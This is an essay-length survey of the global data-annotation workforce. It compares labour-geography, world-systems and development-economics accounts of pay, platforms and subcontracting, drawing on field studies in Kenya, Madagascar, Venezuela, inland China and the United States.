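A client posts a job, and people from many countries bid for it. Bidders usually far outnumber jobs. On one day in October 2018, Upwork listed 164,757 people in the Philippines, of whom only 18,869 had ever worked an hour and earned a dollar. Worldwide, fewer than 7 per cent of those who signed up had found work. Graham and Anwar warn against reading too much into the exact percentages, because some people create a profile and never look for a job. Rich countries had a surplus too, with more than 550,000 profiles in the United States showing no work.

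The client then compares the bidders' ratings, past jobs and rates. Workers learn much less about the client. Eidi, a data-entry worker in Kenya, had spent over a year on one project and knew only her line manager in Uganda.

The bidders also face different costs and have different alternatives. Adele, who did data entry in South Africa, was angry to find people in India and the Philippines bidding less than a dollar. The client could give the job to any of them within minutes, but Adele would have needed a visa and a new home to enter a better-paid labour market. Graham and Anwar quote Harvey's remark that "labour power has to go home every night".

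This difference in mobility gives the client more bargaining power. If Adele refuses the price, the client takes the next bid, while she may have no other offer. Workers could gain some bargaining power by acting together, but they rarely meet. Mukondi, in Kenya, worked close to 80 hours a week and never met a colleague on the same contract who had attended the same university in Nairobi. Local labour law seldom applies to a client abroad.

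The argument depends as much on the surplus of workers as on the client's reach. A client who needs Swahili speakers, or people with a rare qualification, has far fewer bidders to play off against one another. Graham and Anwar also accept that platforms give many people jobs and income they could not otherwise get.

High ratings make workers look skilled. They may reflect good work, but they also reflect who could afford to start on low pay. Graham and Anwar report that clients avoid newcomers without reviews, so one worker, Adele, worked for about a week at less than a dollar an hour to get a good one. They also report that of the 104 South Africans on one platform who had worked 1,000 hours and earned $10,000, all but seven were white, although most South Africans are black. They attribute this largely to white workers' better material conditions.

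### How closely a lead firm controls its vendors

The relationship between a lead firm and its vendors also varies. Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon (2003), in *The governance of global value chains*, explain the variation by how complex the job is, how fully the buyer can put its requirements into instructions, and how capable the suppliers are. Combinations of these factors produce five types of relationship. The theory is older than the annotation industry, but the industry's arrangements fit the types fairly well.

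| Type | Complex job? | Full instructions possible? | Capable suppliers? | Example in data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | Yes | Yes | A client buys simple image tags on an open platform |
| Modular | Yes | Yes | Yes | A specialist vendor segments street scenes with its own tools |
| Relational | Yes | No | Yes | An experienced vendor and its client settle unclear cases together |
| Captive | Yes | Yes | No | A small vendor depends on one client's orders, tools and supervision |
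| Hierarchy | Yes | No | No | The lead firm trains and employs its own annotators |

The type of relationship between a client and a vendor can change during a project. Each time a client tells Sama's analysts how to handle an unusual case, its instructions become more complete. A vendor that asks good questions may therefore become easier to replace, because a client with complete instructions can give them to a cheaper vendor.

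Gereffi and his co-authors rank the types by how unequal the two sides are, from markets, the most equal, to hierarchies, the least. This ranking makes sense for two companies that are both free to leave the deal, but it doesn't fit the worker on an open platform, where the client can reject finished work without paying and the worker may have nowhere else to earn dollars. One dataset can also involve several types, such as a modular contract between client and vendor and a market between the vendor and its annotators.

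### France, Madagascar and Venezuela compared

In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues give the fullest comparison of these arrangements, combining this work on value chains with the sociology of embeddedness. They distinguish arm's-length ties, in which strangers trade for the best price, from embedded ties, in which both sides know each other, share information and solve problems together. They ask which kind of tie goes with which kind of data work, and how workers fare under each.

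In France, the team added 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and vendors to the survey of Foule Factory. Most respondents worked at home and had no contact with colleagues or clients. Just over two thirds had another job. Workers could leave whenever they liked, but the pay was too low and irregular to live on, and few saw any point in learning more about the work or organising to improve it.

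Conditions looked very different in Madagascar, where the team collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four companies in the capital. Workers had employment contracts, computers, supervisors and colleagues, and some vendors' projects for foreign clients lasted several years. Pay was fairly steady and comparable to that in other local outsourcing jobs, but many contracts were short, and wages often came late and were falling behind prices. Many workers were recent graduates who hoped the experience would lead to something better. In Egypt, where the team interviewed managers at three companies, some firms mostly hired young unmarried women who stayed for two or three years.

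The evidence on Venezuela comes from a survey of 2,428 people in Spain and Latin America who used two international platforms, and from interviews with 58 of them. Venezuelans did some of the lowest-paid tasks. Solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, paid between 50 cents and $1.50. A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5, but people worried about what would happen to their pictures.

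One platform had temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, partly to vary the workforce and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the quality problems to power cuts, slow connections and old computers. They had no way to compare error rates on equal equipment, so this explanation is likely but unproven. If they are right, the platform blamed workers for the effects of poor infrastructure and equipment. Some workers wrote scripts to get round the quota, which took a fair amount of skill and put their accounts at risk.

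Workers in the three countries thus differ in their distance from the lead firms and in their ties to them. French workers are close but mostly have arm's-length ties. Malagasy workers are far away with embedded ties, and Venezuelans are far away with hardly any. The team uses the term "deep labour" for an arrangement between an open platform and an office-based company, in which several intermediaries recruit, train and supervise people without employing them. The main example is the chain of four intermediaries between a French voice-assistant checker and an American lead firm. Venezuelans are paid through a looser version of this arrangement. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) describes the network of firms that handles their earnings in digital currencies, which involves fees and financial risk.

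Each arrangement involves a trade-off between flexibility and stability. On an open platform, a client can hire thousands of people for a day with no further obligation to them. Workers can choose when to log in, but they can't count on finding tasks. A client that buys from an office has less flexibility but gets accuracy and discretion, while the workers get steadier pay and can learn from colleagues. Deep labour falls in between, with training and supervision but no employment contract.

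These arrangements can also change quickly within one country. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro report in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that Scale AI's platform Remotasks ran a scheme for Venezuelans from March 2020 to April 2021 that included training and a minimum hourly wage.

Even when a Malagasy annotator's job is stable, the contract is with a small local company under pressure from competitors and gives the annotator no claim on the French client's profits. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that workers lose out mainly because they are outside the lead firm, whatever their legal status. They therefore expect reforms that only turn platform contractors into employees to achieve too little.

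### The people behind the account

Posada's *Embedded Reproduction* examines what enables platform workers to keep working. Between February and August 2021, he interviewed 38 people, most of them Venezuelan, from three unnamed platforms. He uses "embeddedness" in two senses. The work was barely embedded in society, because laws and public institutions did little to protect the workers, but it was embedded in personal networks, on which they depended heavily.

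None of the workers lived alone. María and Rogelio shared two computers with three of their four children, who took over when the parents were tired or cooking lunch. In most households, a woman who did no platform work handled much of the cooking and cleaning. Wilmar's mother-in-law looked after his children and cooked for the family from Monday to Friday. Neighbours also helped each other, and in one community they chose someone to run a shared pump each morning and fill the wells.

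Venezuelan workers helped one another in online groups. The largest had around 12,000 members, while some small private ones charged $3 to $5 a month and checked members' identities. In return, members got Spanish guides to the English instructions, automatic alerts for new tasks and introductions to trustworthy currency traders. Posada found most of his interviewees through such groups, so his study provides little evidence about Venezuelans who work without them.

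The platform often provided most or all of these households' money, so few had the other income that Wallerstein's explanation of low wages relies on. Unpaid work still lowered the cost of keeping an annotator at the computer. It also limited who could become an annotator. In the comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, people with less free time, typically women with care duties, fell behind in the competition for tasks.

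### Has the structure disappeared?

Wallerstein explains a country's position by the kinds of production it has in a single world economy. Labour geographers expect countries in similar positions to differ because their laws, infrastructure and households vary and their workers respond in different ways. Madagascar and Venezuela both sell data work to richer countries, but a Malagasy annotator is more likely to have a contract than a Venezuelan one. This difference supports the labour geographers, since a theory of core and periphery would not have predicted it.

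A world-systems theorist can reply that the work is badly paid in all these arrangements, and that a close study of each office and household may describe the differences well but overlook that the profits keep going to the same few places. Tubaro and colleagues nearly concede this when they attribute the workers' disadvantage in all three countries to their exclusion from the lead firm.

Massey recalls that when some geographers began to study particular localities, some of their Marxist colleagues reacted fiercely. She answered that these critics were picturing places as closed off. A place is distinctive partly because of its mix of connections to the rest of the world, so a study of annotation in Antananarivo has to include the clients in France.

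That reply is convincing about places, but it doesn't show how much change workers can bring about. Much early labour geography concerned trade unions, often in rich countries, and isolated successes. Castree (2007), in *Labour geography*, urged colleagues to define and study workers' action more carefully. Coe and Jordhus-Lier, in *Constrained agency?* (2010), proposed assessing it in relation to the production networks, governments, communities and labour-market intermediaries that surround workers.

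By that standard, the data workers in these studies have modest power. In *Uninvited Protagonists*, Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) distinguish resilience, reworking and resistance, or roughly, getting by, improving one's own situation and openly challenging the terms. They found all three among Spanish-speaking workers in Latin America, but resistance was the least common. Some Venezuelans in Posada's online groups proposed a strike, but nothing came of it because people depended too much on the platform. One participant in *Data Work in Egypt* described a collective complaint about falling rates that ended in a ban, although such efforts occasionally succeed, according to the study.

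Herod's claim that workers help to decide where work goes therefore has only limited support in data work. The best example is the spread of data work among Venezuelans, which increased the supply of labour without raising pay. Stronger evidence would be a lead firm that kept work in a place, or paid more for it, because workers there had organised.

In *Labour geography II*, Strauss objects that this whole debate rests on assumptions about which activities and sites count as labour. Wilmar's mother-in-law never labels images herself, but he relies on her help to have time for labelling. In *The Roles and Intersections of Constrained Labour Agency* (2024), Jordhus-Lier and Coe respond by asking "as whom do workers act?" María acts as an annotator when she takes on a task, and as a mother when she refuses to let her children work full time.

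## Comparative advantage and jobs in development economics

Labour geographers found Malagasy graduates in annotation offices and Venezuelan families sharing computers. Trade and development economists would ask what these people would be doing without foreign clients. If they would otherwise earn less or nothing, most economists count the work as a gain, even at low pay.

### What each country gives up

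The English economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on how much other work each country gives up to produce something, and the country that gives up less has a comparative advantage in it.

Suppose a graduate in a rich country can spend an hour outlining 30 pedestrians or writing software worth $30. A graduate in a poor country outlines only 20 because her connection is slower. Her country's universities produce many graduates, but few employers hire them, so her best alternative is an hour of shop work worth $1.

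| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines per hour | 30 | 20 |
| Value of an hour in the best other job | $30 | $1 |
| Other work given up for each outline | $1 | 5 cents |

The graduate in the rich country produces more in either job, but gives up $1 of software to draw each outline, while the graduate in the poor country gives up only 5 cents of shop work. Both sides gain from trade at any price between those two amounts. At 10 cents an outline, the graduate in the poor country earns $2 an hour instead of $1, and the buyer pays $2 for 20 outlines that would have meant giving up $20 of software. The case for trade gets stronger as local jobs get scarcer, because a country gives up almost nothing when unemployed graduates start labelling images.

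Comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gain. In this example the gain is $19 for each hour the graduate works, and $18 of it goes to the buyer. At 50 cents an outline she would earn $10 an hour and the buyer would still save half. An economist can therefore accept that the exchange is unequal in Emmanuel's sense and still believe that both countries are better off with it.

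### One wage, two verdicts

In January 2023, a data worker in Nigeria earned 127,500 naira, or about $1.50 an hour, according to a payslip described by the news site Context. He rated data for Hugo, a Chicago outsourcing company. His pay was about four times the national minimum wage, so the job looks good to an economist who compares his pay with what the worker might otherwise earn.

Critics compare pay with what the client could afford. One indication of that is Sama's contract with OpenAI, the subject of Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). It set a rate of $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. If Hugo's client paid a similar rate, the Nigerian worker received about 12 per cent of it, and the same $1.50 looks like exploitation.

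Both comparisons are rough. Hugo usually hires university graduates, whose alternative might be a better-paid office job or no job at all, so the minimum wage is a poor guide to what this worker could earn elsewhere. The $12.50 had to cover Sama's managers, offices and other costs, so it could not all have gone into wages. Neither comparison accounts for working conditions. The Nigerian worker said that software tracked his day to the second and that he got overtime pay only when someone had explicitly requested the extra hours. Hugo replied that it limits the working day to eight hours and pays agreed premiums for voluntary overtime.

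Better figures would not end the disagreement, because a job can leave a worker better off and still give the client most of the gain. The choice of comparison affects what people recommend. Those who compare the wage with local alternatives worry that raising it would drive the client away, while those who compare it with the client's budget think the client can afford to pay more.

Employers can also mistake a lack of other jobs for a lack of skill. Muzammil Hussain, founder of the Indian annotation firm Tika Data, told Context that pay would always be low because the job is low-skilled. He also said he had set up in small towns and villages to cut costs, and that $183 to $305 a month was a very good salary there. Anu K, who earned about $220 a month at another Indian firm, had a master's degree and two months' training. The shortage of other jobs in her small town explains her pay at least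 as well as the difficulty of the work.

### Selling abroad without a company

A business that buys services from abroad can seldom tell in advance which suppliers are good. Businesses have usually dealt with this by opening a foreign subsidiary or hiring a large outsourcing firm, which left individuals in poor countries to work for one or the other. Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Global Platform Economy* that platforms are a new offshoring institution that lets these individuals sell directly to foreign clients.

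Lehdonvirta and colleagues analysed 4,927 writing projects and 5,140 graphic-design projects on a large platform from March to August 2013, all hourly jobs for clients in the United States or Canada. They also interviewed 107 platform workers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. On the platform they analysed, clients could check screenshots of a worker's computer, and escrow made payment safer for both sides. Workers' profiles showed completed projects, ratings from earlier clients and test results.

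Economists expect people to refuse online work that pays less than they could earn at home, and the study found that pay did rise with local wages. Its coefficients imply that a writer from a country where the average wage was twice as high earned about 25 per cent more an hour, and a designer about 20 per cent more. But local wages and the number of rival applicants together explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in writers' pay and 24 per cent in designers'.

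In the interviews, workers compared online work with their other options. Ezekiel left a transcription office in Nairobi because platforms paid more and were more flexible. Rica and Joshua, a couple in Manila, did similar work online and in their office jobs. They kept the office jobs because online projects could end abruptly.

Of the details on a worker's profile, the number of completed projects had the strongest link with pay. For writers, an increase of one standard deviation, about 81 projects, was associated with roughly 13 per cent higher pay. A one-standard-deviation increase in client ratings was associated with 9 per cent higher pay, and in skill test scores with 7 per cent. For designers, the figures were 6, 6 and 2 per cent.

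Pay also rose more with experience for people from poorer countries, by 16 per cent for Filipino writers and 7 per cent for American ones. The article presents these figures as returns to one extra project, but its coefficients are for a one-standard-deviation increase in experience. Despite the larger rise, a worker from the poorest country would need about a thousand projects to earn as much as one from the richest.

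### What a verified record is worth

*Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries* (Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons, 2013) looks at who got hired, so it includes the applicants whom clients turned down, which a study of completed projects leaves out. It uses 420,833 applications from January 2012 on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork. They were for 14,617 jobs in which an employer in a rich country had applicants from both rich and poorer countries and hired one person.

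Applicants with more than four earlier jobs on the platform counted as experienced. The study's estimates control for education, test scores, ratings and most other things an employer could see.

| Applicant's country | Chance of being hired, less experienced | Chance of being hired, experienced | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 1.6% | 2.8% | 74% |
| Rich | 6.7% | 8.3% | 23% |

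A verified record raised the chance of being hired proportionally about three times as much for applicants from poorer countries as for those from rich countries. In percentage points, it helped applicants from poorer countries slightly less (1.2 against 1.6), so the gap between the two groups grew from 5.1 to 5.5 points. Inexperienced applicants from rich countries were still more likely to be hired than highly experienced applicants from poorer countries.

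Agrawal and his co-authors attribute the pattern to statistical discrimination, in which employers who know little about an applicant rely on beliefs about the applicant's country. The extra advantage that verified experience gave applicants from poorer countries was larger in fixed-fee jobs, where employers lacked the monitoring tool that came with hourly contracts. This makes more sense if the record mainly reassured employers than if experienced workers were simply better at the job. The journal version, *Does standardized information in online markets disproportionately benefit job applicants* (2016), likewise treats monitoring as a substitute for a verified record.

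The applicants from poorer countries were slightly better educated on average. An employer in Ohio may not know what a degree from Lagos is worth but can easily see that eight other clients have hired the same person, so previous jobs on the platform serve as part of a worker's qualifications.

Neither study is specifically about annotation. Many annotators do tasks at a fixed price for clients who never see their profiles, so a long work record may help them less than it would help a writer or designer.

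### Data work as a development policy

Some vendors and charities use outsourced work to reduce poverty. In impact sourcing, a vendor recruits people who are poor, displaced or struggling to find other jobs, and sells their work to ordinary clients. Supporters can argue that a given wage does the most good for people with the worst alternatives, and that payments from clients can keep a scheme going after donations stop.

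Sama promoted itself as an "ethical AI" company that had helped more than 50,000 people escape poverty, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where half the population was unemployed. The World Bank describes a cooperative in Kenya's Dadaab refugee camp that operates as an agency on Upwork so that experienced freelancers can help newer ones find work.

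A count of people helped does not show how many would have found other work anyway. That requires comparing them with similar people who missed out, as in the randomised trial of Samasource's (now Sama's) programme. People with poor alternatives are also cheap to hire, so recruiting them can serve a social aim, cut costs, or do both, as Hussain's move to the villages did.

The World Bank compares online work with the informal jobs that almost 90 per cent of workers in low-income countries have. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, over 90 per cent of informal workers earned less than $200 a month, compared with 41 per cent of online workers. Online workers still tended to earn more after the Bank allowed for age, education and marital status. But the data on online workers came from a survey at the end of one of the Bank's own projects, so these workers may not be typical. They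 also did many kinds of online work, not only annotation.

The Bank recommends online work as a short-term way to get young people and women into work where local jobs are scarce, but says it will not cure poverty or inequality. It wants governments to extend social insurance to all informal workers instead of treating platform workers as a separate group. In its survey, 73 per cent of online workers in Venezuela and 75 per cent in Nigeria had no pension. The Bank is wary of strict regulation by one country because clients could quickly move the work to another country.

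### Market power, crowding and risk

A buyer with few competitors can keep most of the gain from trade by holding pay below the competitive level, so a low wage may reflect the buyer's power as well as the worker's lack of alternatives. Platforms can have similar power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the ratings and experience workers build up on one site make it harder to switch to another, which could let the platform's owner take a larger share.

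Some economists think workers do better than this suggests. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2022) estimated that workers captured around 40 per cent of the surplus from online knowledge work. The surplus is the difference between the most a client would pay and the least a worker would accept. In the earlier example, a share of that size would give the graduate $8.60 an hour instead of $2.

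In a later version of their paper, Stanton and Thomas explain that applicants compete less directly than one would expect from their number, because workers differ and searching takes clients time and effort. They also conclude that traditional employment rules would leave both workers and clients worse off, because clients would post fewer jobs and hire less often.

These results are less convincing for routine annotation. A designer can show a portfolio and set a price, but someone outlining pedestrians in images usually accepts the posted rate and is easy to replace. The 40 per cent figure also covers only filled jobs, so it excludes people who spent weeks applying without being hired.

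An oversupply of workers weakens their position further. The projects in Lehdonvirta's sample attracted an average of about 20 applicants, and pay tended to be lower when more people applied. An economist can answer that the number of applicants shows that people want the work, and that the remedy is more clients. Until those clients arrive, competition pushes the price in the example from 10 cents an outline towards 5, at which the graduate would be no better off than in the shop.

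Contractors also carry risks that an employer would normally bear. Dinesh Raj, an engineering graduate in southern India, told Context that clients on Mechanical Turk might approve only two of every ten tasks he did. At that rate, a task advertised at 10 cents pays 2 cents on average. The World Bank counters that most other work in poor countries is insecure too, and that online income can act as unemployment insurance when someone loses another job.

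This answer addresses lost income better than harm to health. Du and Okolo cite a 2025 Equidem survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya that recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm. They add that subcontracting makes it unclear which company is responsible. Someone who accepts a job without knowing about such harm cannot weigh it against the pay, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the job was their best choice.

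### Pay and careers over time

Economists argue that pay for the same task differs between countries mainly because workers' other job options differ. These gaps should narrow as clients move work to lower-paid countries and compete for good workers there. Verified work records should speed this up, since clients could pay for proven quality instead of guessing it from a worker's nationality. A large surplus of workers would slow the narrowing.

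As a country's jobs improve, its simplest annotation work should move to poorer countries. Wallerstein expects the same movement but thinks the hierarchy between countries will survive it. Economists are more likely to see the move as a sign that workers have found better jobs.

For individuals, experience should lead to higher pay or a better job. John Anthony Abayari, an annotator in the Philippines, started on 12,000 pesos a month in 2019 and was earning about 40,000 by early 2023, though he told Context that he would leave if he found other work. The World Bank suggests that online work could be a "stepping-stone" to better jobs but warns that it offers no clear career path.

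One annotator's success is weak evidence of how the rest fare. The economists' case would be weaker if most annotators' pay stayed flat as they gained experience, or if after several years they were no better off than similar people who had never done the work. Lasting pay gaps between people with equal records and output would also weaken it, particularly if the other jobs open to them at home had become similar.

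## Is there one global hierarchy or several?

Chinese technology companies send much of their labelling to poorer regions of China, and some Americans do low-paid rating and labelling at home for some of the world's richest companies. Economists and their critics disagree about whether cheap data work abroad is a fair deal, but both usually picture a company in a rich country hiring people in a poor one, which describes neither group well. There are either several hierarchies of data work or a single one that exists within countries as well as between them.

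### Labelling centres in inland China

Wu, Muldoon and Xia, in *Global data empires* (2025), give the most detailed account of the Chinese industry. They visited 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024 and interviewed 192 people, of whom 102 were annotators, team leaders or supervisors. Most of the others were managers, engineers and officials. Industry contacts helped them gain access, so the sites are not a random sample.

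The researchers found that Chinese companies seldom send annotation abroad. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and others move it from their headquarters in the east to provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Henan, a practice the researchers call inland-sourcing. The companies distribute the work through three kinds of organisation.

| | Labelling base | Labelling factory | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | 50–100 workers | 500–1,000 workers | About 20 employees |
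| Clients | One technology company | Several at once | Several, often served through subcontractors |
| Typical workers | Local women, many middle-aged | Vocational students and recent graduates | Engineers and project staff |
| Main appeal to clients | Confidentiality | Complex work on a large scale | Automation and cheap suppliers |

One company, which the researchers call B-Tech, opened a base in 2018 in a Guizhou community where the government had resettled mountain villagers. Contracts at such bases offer 1,500 yuan (about $209) a month plus piece-rate bonuses. Local governments typically charge no rent for at least three years and cover running costs, then subsidise the rent for another five. In return, B-Tech promised local jobs, with priority for women who were middle-aged, divorced or had little schooling. By 2021 it had six bases and planned 17 more. The bases competed for B-Tech's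 tasks, much as vendors abroad compete for Western clients.

Public money also kept workers available when there was nothing to label. In Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, one of the researchers says centres sent idle workers to government training sessions that were really labelling drills. Anyone who signed in received 50 yuan ($7) a day. The local government supplied some of the outside income that, in Wallerstein's account, makes low wages possible.

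It is less clear who employed the base workers. Wu and colleagues describe them in one passage as employees of a local organisation and in another as hired directly by the technology company. In the Sixth Tone account, a centre's legal representative was often the community's secretary. Workers might therefore have had to take a complaint about wages to someone in their own community rather than to B-Tech.

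The factories had more bargaining power. Factory K in Chongqing, which worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Didi and Huawei, got four floors of a skyscraper from the local government for free. It checked applicants' maths grades in the national exam before hiring them for maths tasks. Labels for language models often had to be redone, which would have sharply cut the earnings of anyone on piece rates, so the factory persuaded its client to accept monthly salaries.

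Brokerages, by contrast, pushed pay down by passing tasks to subcontractors in smaller cities, often through middlemen who searched for still cheaper places. One manager remembered rates above 10,000 yuan in 2015 and 2016, when highly educated people did the labelling. At one subcontractor the researchers visited, pay had fallen to between 1,500 and 3,000 yuan a month. They saw wages fall at all three kinds of organisation over five years, partly because software had taken over some of the work. Wallerstein's theory predicts that work will move to poorer places, though here those places were in the same country.

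Some of the cheapest workers had little choice. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged exploitation of student interns in AI industry raises human rights concerns* summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World. A student intern had written on a mayor's message board in 2022 that a school was making more than 160 students label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu said it was unaware of this and expected its suppliers to respect workers' rights. Other workers were glad of the job. A rural labeller named He told Sixth Tone "I like the person I've become" and said the work added to her husband's income and let her look after her children.

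### The double wall

People at major AI companies told Wu and colleagues that strict data rules had created a "double wall" that keeps foreign data out of China and Chinese data in. A company that cannot send its pictures or recordings abroad must have them labelled in China. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 also require companies to train annotators, give them clear guidelines and make labelled data traceable. These requirements are easier to meet in a workplace that the company controls.

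Companies wanted to keep the work under their own control partly because, as one engineer explained, the data a company labels reveals what it plans to develop next. Villages appealed to them because residents knew and trusted one another and had few outside contacts. Even with subsidies, bases often cost more than outside vendors, so cheap labour alone does not explain why companies built them.

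The researchers conclude that security and politics probably mattered more than language. Few poor countries have many Chinese speakers, but tasks such as outlining a car don't require Chinese. The secretary of one resettled community kept saying, "We have to keep people here," and officials wanted jobs in regions that export manufacturing had not reached.

China's labelling industry is not completely closed to foreign business. B-Tech's staff in Guizhou identified refugee shelters for a United Nations project, which suggests that some foreign data gets in. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper for an American advocacy group, reports that several American companies run labelling operations in China to serve Chinese clients. One attraction is that the government can require Chinese AI companies to use data processed on the mainland. For *The race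 to create AI applications is creating demand for training data*, Feng and Cao (2025) visited a centre in north-eastern China set up by Sapien AI, a San Francisco-based company that hires people around the world.

American vendors can hire in China, but Chinese annotators cannot easily sell their labour to American clients. Yang (2026) reports in *An AI job boom?*, based on ten interviews in China and Australia, that people in China cannot use American platforms and risk losing their accounts if they disguise their location. This is almost the reverse of the planetary labour market that Graham and Anwar described, in which workers can at least bid for jobs anywhere.

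### China's labelling policy since the fieldwork

A year after Wu and colleagues finished their fieldwork, the NDRC, China's economic planning body, joined three other government bodies in publishing a national policy for the industry. The *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) set a target of more than 20 per cent annual growth until 2027. They call for labelling bases, tax breaks, government purchases of labelling and skill certificates for labellers.

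The certificates contrast with the industry's history. Local officials had welcomed labelling because it needed no advanced qualifications, but the national policy, as its English translators note, treats it as a high-tech industry for highly educated people. The government may want different work from the labelling that Guizhou's villagers did, or it may be describing similar work in more prestigious terms.

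*数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), an industry survey by the state research institute CAICT and a subsidiary of China Telecom, reports that seven cities with national labelling bases had a combined 58,000 labelling workers and 223 labelling companies, with related output worth more than 8.3 billion yuan. These totals come from the officials in charge of promoting the bases. Five of the seven cities are provincial capitals and none is in Guizhou, so the new jobs may not go to the places that inland-sourcing first reached. Labelling was still a priority in June 2026, when the National Data Administration announced a programme to tackle "annotation bottlenecks", according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

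The 2025 policy also encourages Chinese companies to take on labelling for foreign clients. If many do, China will sell data work abroad while keeping its own data at home, which would make its industry less self-contained than the double wall suggests.

### Kenyans who label for Chinese companies

Some Chinese companies already hire abroad. In *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, a report for Rest of World, Dosunmu and Waithira (2025) describe Ken, who sits at his laptop in Nairobi at three in the morning, replaying clips of waves and yoga poses to decide whether they are in slow motion. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, recruiters find workers, many of them students, through WhatsApp and give them no contract. Shifts last up to 12 hours and pay as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42).

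At that rate, a 12-hour shift pays 45 cents an hour, about a third of what Sama's workers took home while labelling for OpenAI. Someone who worked 26 such shifts in a month would earn about $141, less than the base pay in Guizhou. A Chinese company that wanted only cheap labels would have good reason to hire workers in Kenya.

This reporting does not establish how many Kenyans do such work, and Wu and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies "seldom" outsource to poorer countries, which allows for exceptions. Their fieldwork ended in January 2024 and was entirely in China, so they were unlikely to meet contractors in Nairobi. The two accounts may also describe different tasks. Clips of waves and yoga probably reveal little about a company's plans, so a company may keep sensitive data in its own bases and send the rest wherever labour is cheapest. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, and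 doing so would require records of what each company sends where.

### Do theories of data colonialism need revising?

Wu and colleagues argue that existing theories do not properly account for China. The coloniality school traces today's digital hierarchy to European colonial rule, but China is now the second-largest investor in AI, and its companies did not inherit their inland suppliers from a European empire. Wu and colleagues describe a largely bipolar world in which the United States and China organise AI differently. The American government subsidises chip factories but leaves annotation to companies, while the Chinese government helps run annotation. The researchers reject the question of whether China is a new digital colonial power, because they think colonialism belongs to a different history.

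This is a good argument against tracing every labelling contract back to European rule, but it is weaker against the other theories. Couldry and Mejias already count Chinese technology elites among the winners of data colonialism. Wallerstein's core and periphery can describe Beijing and a Guizhou valley as well as California and Nairobi. Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), a column from a geography lab at the University of Washington, describes a similar pattern inside China. Labelling moves down to local contractors and vocational schools, and the value returns to companies in the big cities.

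Wu and colleagues also contrast the "exploitative structures" of Western data colonialism with a Chinese approach that serves development, sovereignty and political stability. Those aims help explain why the work stays in China, but they don't determine how companies treat the workers. The researchers' own evidence includes falling wages, brokers who search for ever cheaper towns and a factory staffed entirely by student interns. They studied the American side only through other people's publications, most of which concern work sent abroad, so their comparison leaves out low-paid data workers in the United States.

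### Data workers in the United States

Low-paid data work in America is not new, since most of Mechanical Turk's workers once lived there. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) describes this work just before Mechanical Turk closed. The report is by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

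The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay to about $13.60 an hour.

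Subcontracting led to unequal pay even within one project. At GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, people hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages, according to The Nation (2025).

The survey cannot show what a typical American data worker earns. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and workers' networks, and based the wage figure on only 137 answers. In their invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told people that the results would support organisations trying to build workers' power, which may have attracted those with grievances. The survey also included content moderators along with annotators. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the report gives 86 per cent as the share who worry about their finances, but its figures for "often" and "sometimes" total 89.

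AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that conditions in America resemble those in the Global South and that the industry is driving "a race to the bottom" in rich and poor countries alike. Workers in both places do face unpaid waiting, chains of subcontractors and sudden suspensions. But the American workers' $15 an hour is roughly ten times what Sama's Kenyan workers took home. A race to the bottom would also mean that pay was falling, which one survey cannot establish. Google's search raters got a raise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

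Illness and childcare can limit people's choice of jobs much as borders do in Emmanuel's theory, even in a country where wages are high. Over a third of respondents to the American survey had a disability, and several said they needed work they could do from home. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania rated content while her daughter napped because childcare cost too much. In the Chinese fieldwork, mothers in Guizhou ran out of the labelling centre at 4:30 to collect their children from school. These limits may not apply to all data workers, since most of the French platform workers in Tubaro's study had another job.

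### Separate hierarchies or a shared one

The strongest evidence for separate hierarchies is that governments and platforms keep parts of the industry apart. Chinese rules limit where data can go, local subsidies influence where bases open, and American platforms exclude workers in China. Some American data work may also be separate because of the knowledge it requires. If judging search results for American users requires living in the United States, a worker in Kenya could not replace an American one, even at a tenth of the price.

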